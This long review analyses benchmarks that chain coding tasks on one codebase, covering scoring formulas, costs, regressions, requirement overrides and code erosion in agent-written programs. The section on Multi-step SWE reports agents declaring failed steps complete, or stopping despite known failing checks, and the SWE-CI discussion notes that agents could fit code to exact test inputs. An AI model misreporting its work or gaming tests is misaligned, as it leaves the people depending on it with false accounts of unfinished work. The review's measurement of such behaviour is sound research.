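With γ = 1, A scores (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.675 and B scores (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75, so B leads. With γ = 2, A scores (0.8 + 2.4 + 6.4 + 14.4)/30 = 0.80 and B scores (1.6 + 3.6 + 5.6 + 9.6)/30 = 0.68, so A leads. A scores higher than B when γ is above about 1.27.

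Since n(c) is a total, it doesn't show which tests passed. Between rounds 2 and 3, B may have broken ten tests, or it may have broken fifteen and fixed the five that were still failing. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, raises the same problem with comparing an agent before and after an update, and recommends reporting the shares of cases gained and lost separately. The tests in each round could be reported the same way.

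### What justifies a choice of gamma?

Chen and colleagues set γ at 1 or more to measure maintainability, which an international standard for software quality defines as how well people can modify a program without adding defects. Code that stays easy to change should still perform well in late rounds. This is a reason to give later rounds more weight, but it doesn't determine how much more.

Late rounds also differ from early ones in ways unrelated to maintainability. In SWE-CI, most of the progress comes in the first four rounds, which Chen and colleagues attribute to agents resolving the easy requirements first. A high γ therefore also rewards agents that are good at difficult requirements, even if their code is no easier to maintain.

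I think the most defensible choice depends on who uses the intermediate versions.

If people use every version, each one matters equally and γ should be 1. If only the finished program matters, the evaluator can score just the last round and leave out γ. A γ above 1 suits projects whose early versions get some use. A γ below 1 can also make sense, because a feature that arrives early is useful for longer. Chen and colleagues tried such values to see which models favoured quick gains.

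The effect of γ also depends on the number of rounds. Over 20 rounds, the maximum in SWE-CI, a γ of 2 puts 97 percent of the weight on the last five. A γ of 1.1 puts 45 percent there, compared with 25 percent under equal weights. An evaluator who chooses γ after seeing the results can sometimes determine which agent ranks first, so it is safer to fix the value in advance and show the ranking over a range of values, as Chen and colleagues do.

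They also describe the share of tasks fully solved by the end as the limit of EvoScore when γ becomes very large. This is not quite right, because in the limit only the last round counts, but an agent still gets partial credit for it. In the example, Agent A would score 0.9 without having solved the task.

### Tokens, time and money

Two agents with the same success rate may use very different amounts of resources. The usual measures are the number of tokens the model reads and writes, the number of model calls, the elapsed time and the price, each per step or per chain. A waiting developer notices the elapsed time, but it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

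The price depends on the kind of token. Providers charge less for input that the model has recently processed and stored, known as cached input. This matters for agents because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every call. For a step with C cached input tokens, U other input tokens and O output tokens, the cost is:

cost = (C × p_C + U × p_U + O × p_O) / 1,000,000

Each p is the provider's price per million tokens of that kind. Cuadron and Gupta did not measure how much of the input was cached, so they assumed 98 percent for every model.

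An agent that makes fewer calls can still cost more to run. In the main runs, GPT-6 Astra made a median of 182 calls per chain and Kimi K3 made 388. In an earlier set of runs on the same chains, Astra's estimated cost averaged $22.03 per chain and Kimi's averaged $9.88.

Cost per chain can also fall while the cost of each successful fix rises. Jin and colleagues report that an agent using GPT-5.5 with the full conversation history cost an average of $6.00 per chain with resets and $5.60 when it built on its own code. However, the agent solved fewer bugs without resets. Dividing by the number of successful fixes gives about $2.86 per fix with resets and $3.76 without them.

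Cost per solved step is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't show whether inherited code makes the same work more expensive, because the agent may solve different steps when it starts from its own code than when it starts from the developers' code. Suppose an agent starting from the developers' code solves an easy step with 10,000 tokens and a hard one with 90,000. Starting from its own code, it solves only the easy step, with 12,000 tokens. Its average per solved step falls from 50,000 tokens to 12,000, even though the easy step took 20 percent more tokens.

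Including the failed steps doesn't fix this, because some failures take much less effort than others. For six of the nine models in *Multi-step SWE*, the median failed step used 24 to 37 percent of its time limit, but Qwen 3.8 Max ran close to the limit in 39 percent of its failures. If inherited code makes an agent give up sooner, its average effort goes down.

Pan and colleagues therefore compare effort only on steps that the agent solved under both conditions, with all earlier tests passing. For each step, they calculate log((x_A + 1)/(x_D + 1)), where x_A is the number of tokens or model calls from agent history and x_D is the number from developer history. A value of 0 means equal effort, and the logarithm makes a doubling and a halving equal in size. The median for tokens was +0.03, or about 3 percent more tokens from agent history.

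Only 325 of the 1,996 pairs of attempts qualified for this comparison, and they are probably easier than the rest. If inherited code makes a step so hard that the agent fails it, that step is left out of the effort figures and counts only in the success rate.

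## How do agents do when tasks are chained on one codebase?

Coding agents complete fewer requests when they build on their own code than when each request starts from the developers' version of the code. Three of the main chained benchmarks have tested agents both ways, and in all three, nearly every model did worse when building on its own code. The size of the drop depends heavily on the project and the scoring rule.

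Three sets of task chains come from the history of real projects. Chen and colleagues built SWE-CI from pairs of older and newer commits. *SWE-Milestone*, first released as EvoClaw, groups commits into larger pieces of work. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built SWE-STEPS from sequences of pull requests.

Two other benchmarks, Multi-step SWE (Zeng and colleagues) and *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), give the agent a series of written requests. Shen, Chen and colleagues wrote 26 chains of their own, in which some requests deliberately contradict earlier ones.

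| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Chain length | Languages | What carries forward | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI, by Chen and colleagues | 100 pairs of commits from 68 projects | Up to 20 rounds | Python | Code | Claude Opus models lead; most models fully solve under half the tasks |
| *SWE-Milestone* | 98 milestones from 7 projects | 9 to 23 milestones | Go, Java, Python, Rust, TypeScript | Code and conversation | Score of 38.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
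| SWE-STEPS, by Shastry and colleagues | 963 pull requests from 6 projects, in 168 chains | 3 to 11 pull requests | Python | Code and conversation | 48.8% of pull requests on a 15-chain subset (GPT-5.2 Chat) |
| Multi-step SWE, by Zeng and colleagues | 574 steps in 69 chains, based on standards, releases and existing libraries | 5 to 15 steps | Nine | Code and, in most chains, a handoff note | 18.5% of chains (Claude Opus 5.5) |
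| EvoCode-Bench, by Shen and colleagues | 227 requests in 26 chains, written by engineers | 5 to 15 rounds | Several | Code and conversation | 54.0% of rounds, best of four attempts (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest. The SWE-Milestone and SWE-STEPS tests also used models several generations older than Claude Opus 5.5.

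Other benchmarks chain different kinds of work. *SWE-Chain* (2026) has 12 chains of package upgrades, each from one release to the next, and nine combinations of model and harness resolved 44.8 percent on average. Jin and colleagues built chains of bug fixes from six existing benchmarks. In SlopCodeBench, the agent keeps extending a program it wrote from scratch.

### Where the requests come from

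To build SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues searched all Python projects on GitHub and kept 4,923 that had a test suite, at least three years of active maintenance and more than 500 stars. They then split each project's history into stretches during which its dependencies stayed the same, and used the two ends of each stretch as a starting commit and a goal. They discarded most of the 8,311 candidate pairs, usually because they could not get the tests to run, and kept the 100 with the longest histories from the remaining 137. The start and goal are 71 commits apart on average. The architect agent decides what to ask for and in what order, rather than using those commits as the steps of the task.

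*SWE-Milestone* keeps more of the original history. A milestone is a group of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. For each of the seven projects, a set of agents called DeepCommit sorts the commits into milestones and builds a graph of which milestones depend on which. Human experts then check the written specifications. A milestone becomes available once the agent being tested has submitted all the milestones it depends on. The average task has 17 fail-to-pass tests, which check the new functionality, and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing functionality still works.

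Shastry and colleagues built each chain by putting pull requests from the same period of a project in order. Pull requests that are close in time may be unrelated, and only 48.7 percent of the chains contain any that depend on one another. In the rest, an agent's earlier code might hardly affect its work on the next pull request.

The steps in Multi-step SWE are much larger, with a time limit of two to four hours each. Twenty chains follow successive versions of a standard or tool, and 18 follow the releases of a project. In another 13, the agent moves an old codebase to newer frameworks, and in the other 18 it speeds up one part of a library after another. In the PHP chain, the agent first writes an interpreter for PHP 5.6, a step whose reference solution has about 37,000 lines. It then updates that interpreter through to version 8.4. Wherever possible, Zeng and colleagues built both the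 instructions and the hidden tests from existing material, such as a language's official manual and test suite. This makes the tests less likely to check details that are missing from the instructions.

Shen and colleagues had engineers write each EvoCode-Bench chain by hand, with a reference solution and tests for every round. The tests check only what the program does when it runs, because two correct solutions may be organised differently. An agent's run ends at the first round it fails, and all later rounds score zero.

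### Does SWE-CI test changing requirements?

The requirements in SWE-CI come from the tests of the goal version, so one could object that nothing in the task really changes. Readers can check this against the prompts that Chen and colleagues published.

The architect agent works from a folder with full details of each test that should pass but does not. The programmer agent works from the architect's requirements, but its prompt also allows it to open the test files. Every round uses the goal version's tests.

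The objection is therefore largely right. A SWE-CI agent can read in round 1 what the program must do by round 20, whereas a developer who builds version 1 of tally does not know that version 5 will add refunds. The requirements change between rounds only because the agent's own code changes. Later requirements also can't contradict earlier ones, since the goal version passes all the tests at once. In this respect, SWE-CI is more like a whole-release task from SWE-EVO split into rounds than like working for a user who changes their mind. Because there are no hidden tests, an agent could also write code that fits only the exact test inputs, although Chen and colleagues report no sign of this.

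The same model normally plays both roles, so a low score may come from badly chosen requirements as well as from bad code.

SWE-CI still tests whether an agent can keep a program working through many rounds of its own changes. Its prompts make the task harder than ordinary work because they forbid both agents, the architect and the programmer, to run tests. The programmer learns that it has broken something only if the architect lists the failure in a later round. The ban on running tests may be one reason most of the 20 models had a zero-regression rate below 25 percent. Agents that can run the test suite before they finish would probably do better.

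Chen and colleagues also report that regressions become more frequent in later rounds for most models. They found this trend in 12 of the 20 models, not many more than the 10 expected by chance.

### The gap between isolated and continuous scores

In *SWE-Milestone*, models score above 80 percent when each milestone starts from the developers' code, but no higher than 38 percent when they work through a whole dependency graph on their own code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 93.2 to 21.1 percent.

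The score for a milestone combines two quantities. Recall is the share of its fail-to-pass tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests that the agent fixed with those that it broke:

- precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent fixes 15 of 17 new tests and breaks 30 of 6,218 old ones (about 0.5%), its recall is 15/17, or 0.88, and its precision is 16/46, or 0.35. The broken tests lower its score by almost half, to 0.50.

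As the agents worked through the milestones, their cumulative recall rose at a nearly steady rate, while their cumulative precision levelled off. *SWE-Milestone* concludes that agents can still build new features but cannot stop regressions from accumulating. The way regressions are counted may exaggerate this problem. The definitions suggest that the pass-to-pass tests are those that passed on the developers' version before the milestone. If so, a test that the agent broke at milestone 2 and never repaired lowers precision again at milestones 3, 4 and 5. Precision would then level off even if the agent made no new mistakes.

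Agents rarely complete a milestone with every test passing. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 13.4 percent. Most of the solved milestones came early and depended on few others.

The results of Shastry and colleagues look more uniform than they are. They tested five models on a subset of 15 chains with 80 pull requests, in three ways. Totals from their results table, over all five models, are as follows:

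| Setting | Pull requests solved, out of 400 | Whole chains solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pull request on the developers' code | 217 (54%) | 8 |
| In sequence on the agent's own code | 160 (40%) | 9 |
| All requests in one document at the start | 149 (37%) | 5 |

Shastry and colleagues say that testing tasks in isolation overstates success by as much as 20 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22.5 points when tasks were chained, falling from 66.3 to 43.8 percent, but GPT-5.2 Chat lost only 7.5. The size of the drop depends even more on the project. Two chains from sqlglot, a library that translates between database languages, account for 34 of the 57 pull requests lost when tasks were chained. On the other 13 chains, the average drop is under 8 points.

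A larger subset of 50 chains gives firmer support. On that subset, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini fell from 43.5 to 25.7 percent, and the drop is still 17 points when sqlglot is excluded. Gemini 3 Flash fell by about 20 points, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the sequential runs used that model or the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Part of the drop comes from stricter grading, because an agent working in sequence must also pass the tests from earlier pull requests. The agent also keeps its conversation history, as in *SWE-Milestone*, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the inherited code.

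The third setting gives agents all the requirements in advance to test whether planning for them helps. These models did slightly worse that way, even though they made a plan first and had the same total number of attempts.

EvoCode-Bench also has two scores. The multi-round score gives credit for a round if at least one of four attempts reaches it and passes all the tests that apply at that point. The single-round score comes from one attempt at each round, starting from the reference solution to the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 has a multi-round score of 54.0 percent and a single-round score of 76.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest single-round score of the 13 models, 78.9 percent, but ranks third on the multi-round score, with 44.0 percent.

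Some of this gap follows from the rule that a run ends at the first failure. An agent that passes each round with probability 0.767, regardless of earlier results, would score about 33 percent on a nine-round chain with a single attempt, and about 69 percent when the best of four independent attempts counts. The rule alone could therefore explain about 8 of Claude Opus 4.7's 23 points. It could explain more if all four attempts tend to fail on hard chains.

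Shen and colleagues also report that, of the rounds that failed in the multi-round test, the same model could solve 57 percent when it started from the reference solution. This share rises from 15 percent at round 1 to more than 80 percent after round 12. They take this as evidence that the agents' own code holds them back, but most of these rounds count as failed only because the run ended before the agent received the request. The comparison counts 2,931 failures at round 7, whereas a separate analysis of tokens found only 54 failed attempts at round 6.

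The round-by-round results also don't show that failure becomes more likely as a chain goes on. Averaged over the 13 models, the multi-round pass rate falls from 46.7 percent at round 1 to 21.3 percent at round 5. A failed run never resumes, so this rate can only go down. The survival rate from each round to the next is more informative:

| Moving from | Share of model-and-chain pairs that survive |
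|---|---|
| Round 1 to 2 | 78% |
| Round 2 to 3 | 74% |
| Round 3 to 4 | 85% |
| Round 4 to 5 | 93% |

More than half of the pairs failed at round 1 in all four attempts, before the agent had any of its own earlier work to build on. After that, the losses became smaller. The surviving pairs are probably easier than average, but nothing here suggests that failures speed up.

### How errors spread along a chain

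*SWE-Milestone* tracks individual faults using what it calls error chains. When a test that used to pass starts to fail, the researchers follow it through each later milestone until the agent fixes it or the run ends. They did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the strongest pairing of a model with its own company's harness.

An event in an error chain may be the original failure, a failure inherited from an earlier milestone, a test that could not run, or a repair. Inherited failures and tests that could not run make up a growing share of events as the work goes on. A single mistake that stops the program from compiling can prevent hundreds of tests from running. The number of failing tests late in a run is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

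A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the agent's changes with the developers' and classified how each error chain began. Logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program incorrectly, made up about 57 percent of all events. The rest came from missing pieces and unnecessary changes that broke something. No human check of these labels was reported, so the exact share is uncertain.

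Running tests seems to help but doesn't guarantee a good result. In *SWE-Milestone*, the agents with the lowest scores kept editing the same files and rarely ran tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran tests more often than most agents and still scored poorly.

Errors can also spread through the conversation. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify the 45 pull requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed when working in sequence. It judged that in 20 of them, the agent had gone back to work on an earlier request. In one case from pandas, a data analysis library, the agent was supposed to fix a crash in a function that reads nested data. It ran the tests, saw output that belonged to a pull request it had handled two steps before, and rewrote that feature instead. The agent had lost track of its task even though the inherited code was fine, and a fresh conversation might have prevented this.

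Shastry and colleagues also measured code health with SonarQube, a program that inspects source code without running it. They compared how two of its measures changed under the agents and under the human developers, on chains of more than five pull requests. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow, and the SQALE index estimates how long it would take to fix the maintainability problems SonarQube finds.

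On Haystack, a library for building AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro solved all seven pull requests in sequence, but the SQALE index, an estimate of technical debt, rose sharply towards the end for its code while staying near zero for the developers' code. On moto, a tool for testing cloud software, complexity rose steadily with Gemini's changes but often fell with the developers' changes, perhaps because they tidied the code as they worked.

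On pandas, sqlglot and DVC, a tool for managing data versions, the agents' curves are flat or erratic. Shastry and colleagues attribute this to the agents failing to write the necessary code. An agent that leaves out a feature adds no complexity, so these measures mean little unless the agent has also implemented the features. Even where the pattern is clear, it is based on only a handful of chains.

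### Large steps and early stopping

Multi-step SWE tested nine models on 69 chains, 38 of which no model solved in any attempt. Across all models, agents solved 15.0 percent of the optimisation chains and 13.9 percent of the migrations, but only 5.1 percent of the chains that follow a project's releases and 2.9 percent of those that follow a standard or tool through its versions.

In the optimisation chains, the agent's code has to run faster than the reference solution. In 88.2 percent of the failed steps, the code was correct but too slow.

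The Ethereum chain shows why a decline can be hard to interpret. The agent builds a tool that executes Ethereum transactions and takes it through 14 revisions of the blockchain's rules. Of the 36 attempts, 15 passed the first step, 10 to 12 passed each of steps 8 to 11, and 3 to 6 passed each of the last three. Accumulated errors may have caused the decline, but the last revisions also add difficult cryptography.

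Agents rarely fail these steps for lack of time. Only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 final reports and had Claude Opus 5.5 sort them by why the agent had stopped, without showing it whether the step had passed. Repeating this for 209 of the steps gave the same label about 95 percent of the time.

In 52 percent of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 percent, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. It blamed the time limit in only 3 percent, and in the remaining 19 percent it left no report.

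An agent's report of success is therefore weak evidence that a step succeeded. Across all models, 65 percent of steps failed, compared with 57 percent of those the agent reported as complete without reservation. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more useful. Overall, 43 percent of its steps failed, compared with 26 percent of those it reported as complete without reservation.

Agents often stopped because their own tests passed. An agent that misreads a specification will usually repeat the misreading in its tests, so the tests pass anyway. In one chain about web page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests had two cases for these elements and the hidden tests had 22. In successful runs, agents more often compared their program with something independent. In a chain about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an outside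 test suite from packages available on the machine and fixed the faults it revealed.

When an agent falsely reports success, the next step starts from the unfinished work. Nobody tells the agent to go back, so it will do so only if it discovers the fault itself.

### When a new requirement overrides an old one

Some requests tell the agent to undo what an earlier request asked for. In one Multi-step SWE chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua, starting with version 5.1 and ending with 5.5. In Lua 5.1 and 5.2, all numbers have one type, and a program that divides 10 by 2 prints 5. Lua 5.3 adds a separate type for whole numbers, but division still produces the original type, so the same program prints 5.0.

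An interpreter that was right at step 2 is therefore wrong at step 3, even though its code hasn't changed. As in SWE-Maintain, every old test that the new rule affects must be changed or retired. A correct program will fail if one is missed, but removing too many tests lets real regressions go unnoticed.

Zeng and colleagues allow an override only where the published standard or release itself changes the behaviour. Shen and colleagues plan their overrides. They label each request as an extension (it adds something), a correction (it adjusts existing behaviour), a conflict (it overturns a basic assumption), or a combination of these. Of the 227 rounds, 110 include a correction or a conflict.

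*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one of these chains, in which the agent writes a tool called buildctl that runs build jobs. The first request says that when one job fails, independent jobs should keep running. The fifth request reverses this by requiring the tool to start no more jobs after a failure and mark the remaining ones as cancelled, unless the user chooses the old behaviour with a new option. The agent has to change how the tool runs jobs, add the new status to the reports and correct the totals, without breaking features added by the requests in between.

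Overrides can also build on one another. In another chain, the agent writes a tool that processes data files and stores a checksum for each, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. In round 5, the agent has to switch to a different type of checksum and move the checksums from separate files into a single list. In round 10, it has to rename the field that holds them. An agent that left traces of the first format in round 5 may run into them again in round 10.

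It is unclear whether overrides are harder than other requests, because nearly all of the difference in pass rates in the first three rounds could come from when the requests appear. In those rounds, agents passed 43.2 percent of extensions, 31.9 percent of corrections and 25.0 percent of conflicts, which Shen and colleagues read as a sign that revising a requirement adds difficulty. But round 1 has the highest pass rate and contains only extensions, since there is nothing yet to correct or overturn. The average pass rate is 31.7 percent for rounds 2 and 3 together, almost the same as for corrections, and 26.9 percent for round 3 alone, close to the rate for conflicts. In rounds 4 to 6, the pass rates for the three types are within one percentage point of each other.

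The type of request does seem to affect how agents fail. Shen and colleagues had a model label the failed rounds and then checked the labels by hand:

| Main cause of failure | Extension | Correction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour missing | 90.1% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Earlier behaviour broken | 2.4% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Overridden behaviour still present | – | – | 14.9% |

Agents mostly failed because they had not met the current requirements, although about one conflict failure in seven happened because the program still followed the old requirement. The labels do not support the claim in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* that regressions are "the real bottleneck" in this benchmark. Regressions caused 35 percent of the strongest models' failures at round 2, but that was only about six of 17.

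A written specification might help an agent keep track of which requirements still apply. In four of the EvoCode-Bench chains, the requirements are in a file that the benchmark updates, and the agent may be told only that the file has changed. The average multi-round score on these chains was 50.1 percent, compared with about 21 percent on the others. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* takes this to mean that agents more than doubled their success by keeping a requirements document. But the file came with the task, so the result doesn't show whether agents do better when they choose to write one themselves. With only four such chains, the difference could also come from easier tasks.

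## Does agent-written code get worse as it is extended?

Passing tests don't show how easy a program will be to change, so Orlanski and colleagues also measure how repetitive and tangled the code is after every step of SlopCodeBench. In most runs, both increased as the agent extended the code. The evidence that agents do worse than human developers in this respect is weaker.

### Building a program in stages

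SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that a leading agent could solve in one go. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its folder from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code.

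The specifications describe only what a user would see, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The tests are hidden and run the finished program from outside, so they give no hints about its structure either. The programs could be written in any language, but the published runs all use Python.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code:

1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
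2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It finds code by structure. A pattern such as `$X == $X` should match any comparison of something with itself.
4. It accepts more complex search rules and can rewrite the code it finds.
5. It also supports Go, Rust and Java.

The quickest solution at the first checkpoint is a single function that opens each Python file and searches its text. This works until the third checkpoint, when the tool has to analyse the grammar of three languages. An agent that built Python into its search function must rewrite that function at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. Putting the language-specific parts behind a common interface would let it add each new language separately. In one run, the search function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

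Three solve rates measure how often agents succeed. A checkpoint is strictly solved if the program passes all the tests from that checkpoint and earlier ones, solved in isolation if it passes all the checkpoint's new tests, and core solved if it passes the new tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with the function's length to get its mass:

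- mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)
- erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Here CC(f) is the cyclomatic complexity of function f and SLOC(f) is its number of lines of code. The square root makes length count less than complexity.

Suppose tally has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and each small one has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8. The table shows how some simple changes affect the score.

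| Change to the program | Mass above the threshold | Total mass | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Split the large function into four, each with complexity 5 and 25 lines | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Split it into two, each with complexity 10 and 50 lines | 0 | 191 | 0 |
| Split it into two, each with complexity 11 and 50 lines | 156 | 206 | 0.76 |
| Keep it and add four small functions, each with complexity 5 and 25 lines | 200 | 350 | 0.57 |

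One extra branch in each half of the split function raises the erosion score from 0 to 0.76. Adding small functions lowers the score, even though the large function is as hard to change as before. These jumps partly average out over hundreds of programs, but the score for any one program can be misleading.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code or duplicate other code) / (all lines of code)

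A line that meets both conditions counts once. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for patterns such as needless checks for empty lists. They based the rules on observed cases of verbose code, on good practice and on complaints on social media. Because the rules target waste that agents produce, they may miss bad habits that are more common among people.

### How the code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in their makers' own harnesses. Between the first and last checkpoints of a problem, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

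In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool that manages computing resources. Its main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python library to read the options users type. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options with seven near-identical pairs of branches. The function had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92.

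Most of the rise in verbosity came from this kind of copying. Duplication nearly doubled over the course of a problem, while the density of lines that matched the rules for wasteful code hardly changed.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, suggests two possible causes in how companies train models. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, tend to favour longer answers. A common method of reinforcement learning also has a bias that lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. Studies of code quality provide no direct evidence of either effect, and neither would explain why agents put so much new logic into already complex functions.

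GPT-5.5 had the highest strict solve rate, 14.8 percent (29 of 196 checkpoints), and no agent strictly solved every checkpoint of any problem. In half of the problems, GPT-5.5 never passed all the tests, even at the first checkpoint, where it had no earlier code to build on. Much of the low solve rate must therefore come from the difficulty of the hidden tests.

In SlopCodeBench, the core solve rate fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The benchmark has no reset baseline, so this decline doesn't measure the harm from inherited code. Erosion hardly correlates with whether the agent passes the next checkpoint.

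### The comparison with human code

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
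| Change in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Change in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The share of histories in which erosion rose is probably the fairest comparison, because it measures each program against its own earlier state. The difference between agent-written and human projects is large for erosion but small for verbosity, since most human projects also became more verbose.

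The rates of change are harder to compare because a checkpoint and a sampled commit represent different amounts of work. A checkpoint adds a whole feature, and even late in a problem the agents' changes amount to about 30 percent of the program's lines. The work between two sampled commits may be a small fraction of a large project. If the human rate is accurate, it would add about 0.15 to a repository's erosion over 29 sampled commits, the average number in this panel. The agents' rate would add about 0.12 over a problem of average length. Agents erode their code faster per step, but they may not erode it faster for a given amount of growth. Orlanski and colleagues give no figures for erosion relative to growth.

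The averages also come from different kinds of programs. The agents' programs are new and small, and one long function can dominate a small program's score. The human repositories are maintained projects, so the panel leaves out many that people abandoned, perhaps because the code had become too hard to change. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars average 0.33 for erosion, so popularity makes little difference, but stars don't measure size or age.

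A high score can also reflect a reasonable choice. The Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. SciPy, a large and mature scientific library, has an erosion of 0.44.

The agents may have done only what they were told. The basic prompt is an instruction to implement a program that fully meets the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." It includes no request for code that is easy to extend, and the agent doesn't know what the next checkpoint will require. A maintainer, by contrast, usually expects to work on the same project for years. Giving human developers the same 36 sets of specifications, one checkpoint at a time, would be a better comparison.

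### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund *SlopCode Bench*, runs a leaderboard for the benchmark with scores for newer models. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does.

| Model and effort | Strictly solved | Core solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
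| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |

The best strict rate has barely increased. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. The leaderboard has no runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

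Verbosity has improved more than erosion. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository. Erosion remains well above the human average in all of these runs and depends heavily on effort. With the same version of Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion score of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra high. The extra-high run cost four times as much and strictly solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

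These scores are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next. Dex Horthy of HumanLayer argues that it does, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's profile *Dex Horthy* (2026), which cites SlopCodeBench data and a failed experiment at HumanLayer. Horthy has a commercial interest in the argument because HumanLayer's business is based on it.

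Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. Claude Opus 4.6 had a verbosity of 0.32 on an earlier version of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI, but what appears to be the same run has 0.44 on the current one. Orlanski also notes in *gpt 5 4 oddities* that the erosion formula replaced an earlier composite measure. But the current leaderboard matches the published paper for the older models, so the human average of 0.19 is probably a fair reference for GPT-6 Astra's 0.16.

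### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to improve code quality. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy the code.

| Model | Prompt | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
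| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity came close to the human figure of 0.19. A few lines of instructions can remove most of the gap between this model and the human repositories. But GPT-5.5 strictly solved 11 fewer checkpoints, and the two prompts raised costs by 12 percent on average.

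According to Orlanski and colleagues, the prompts improved the initial quality of the code but did not slow its decline. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, where the code improved from start to end. The wording may partly explain the general result. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt includes an instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes", which discourages the agent from reorganising old code. However, the code also declined with the plan-first prompt, which includes an instruction to tidy.

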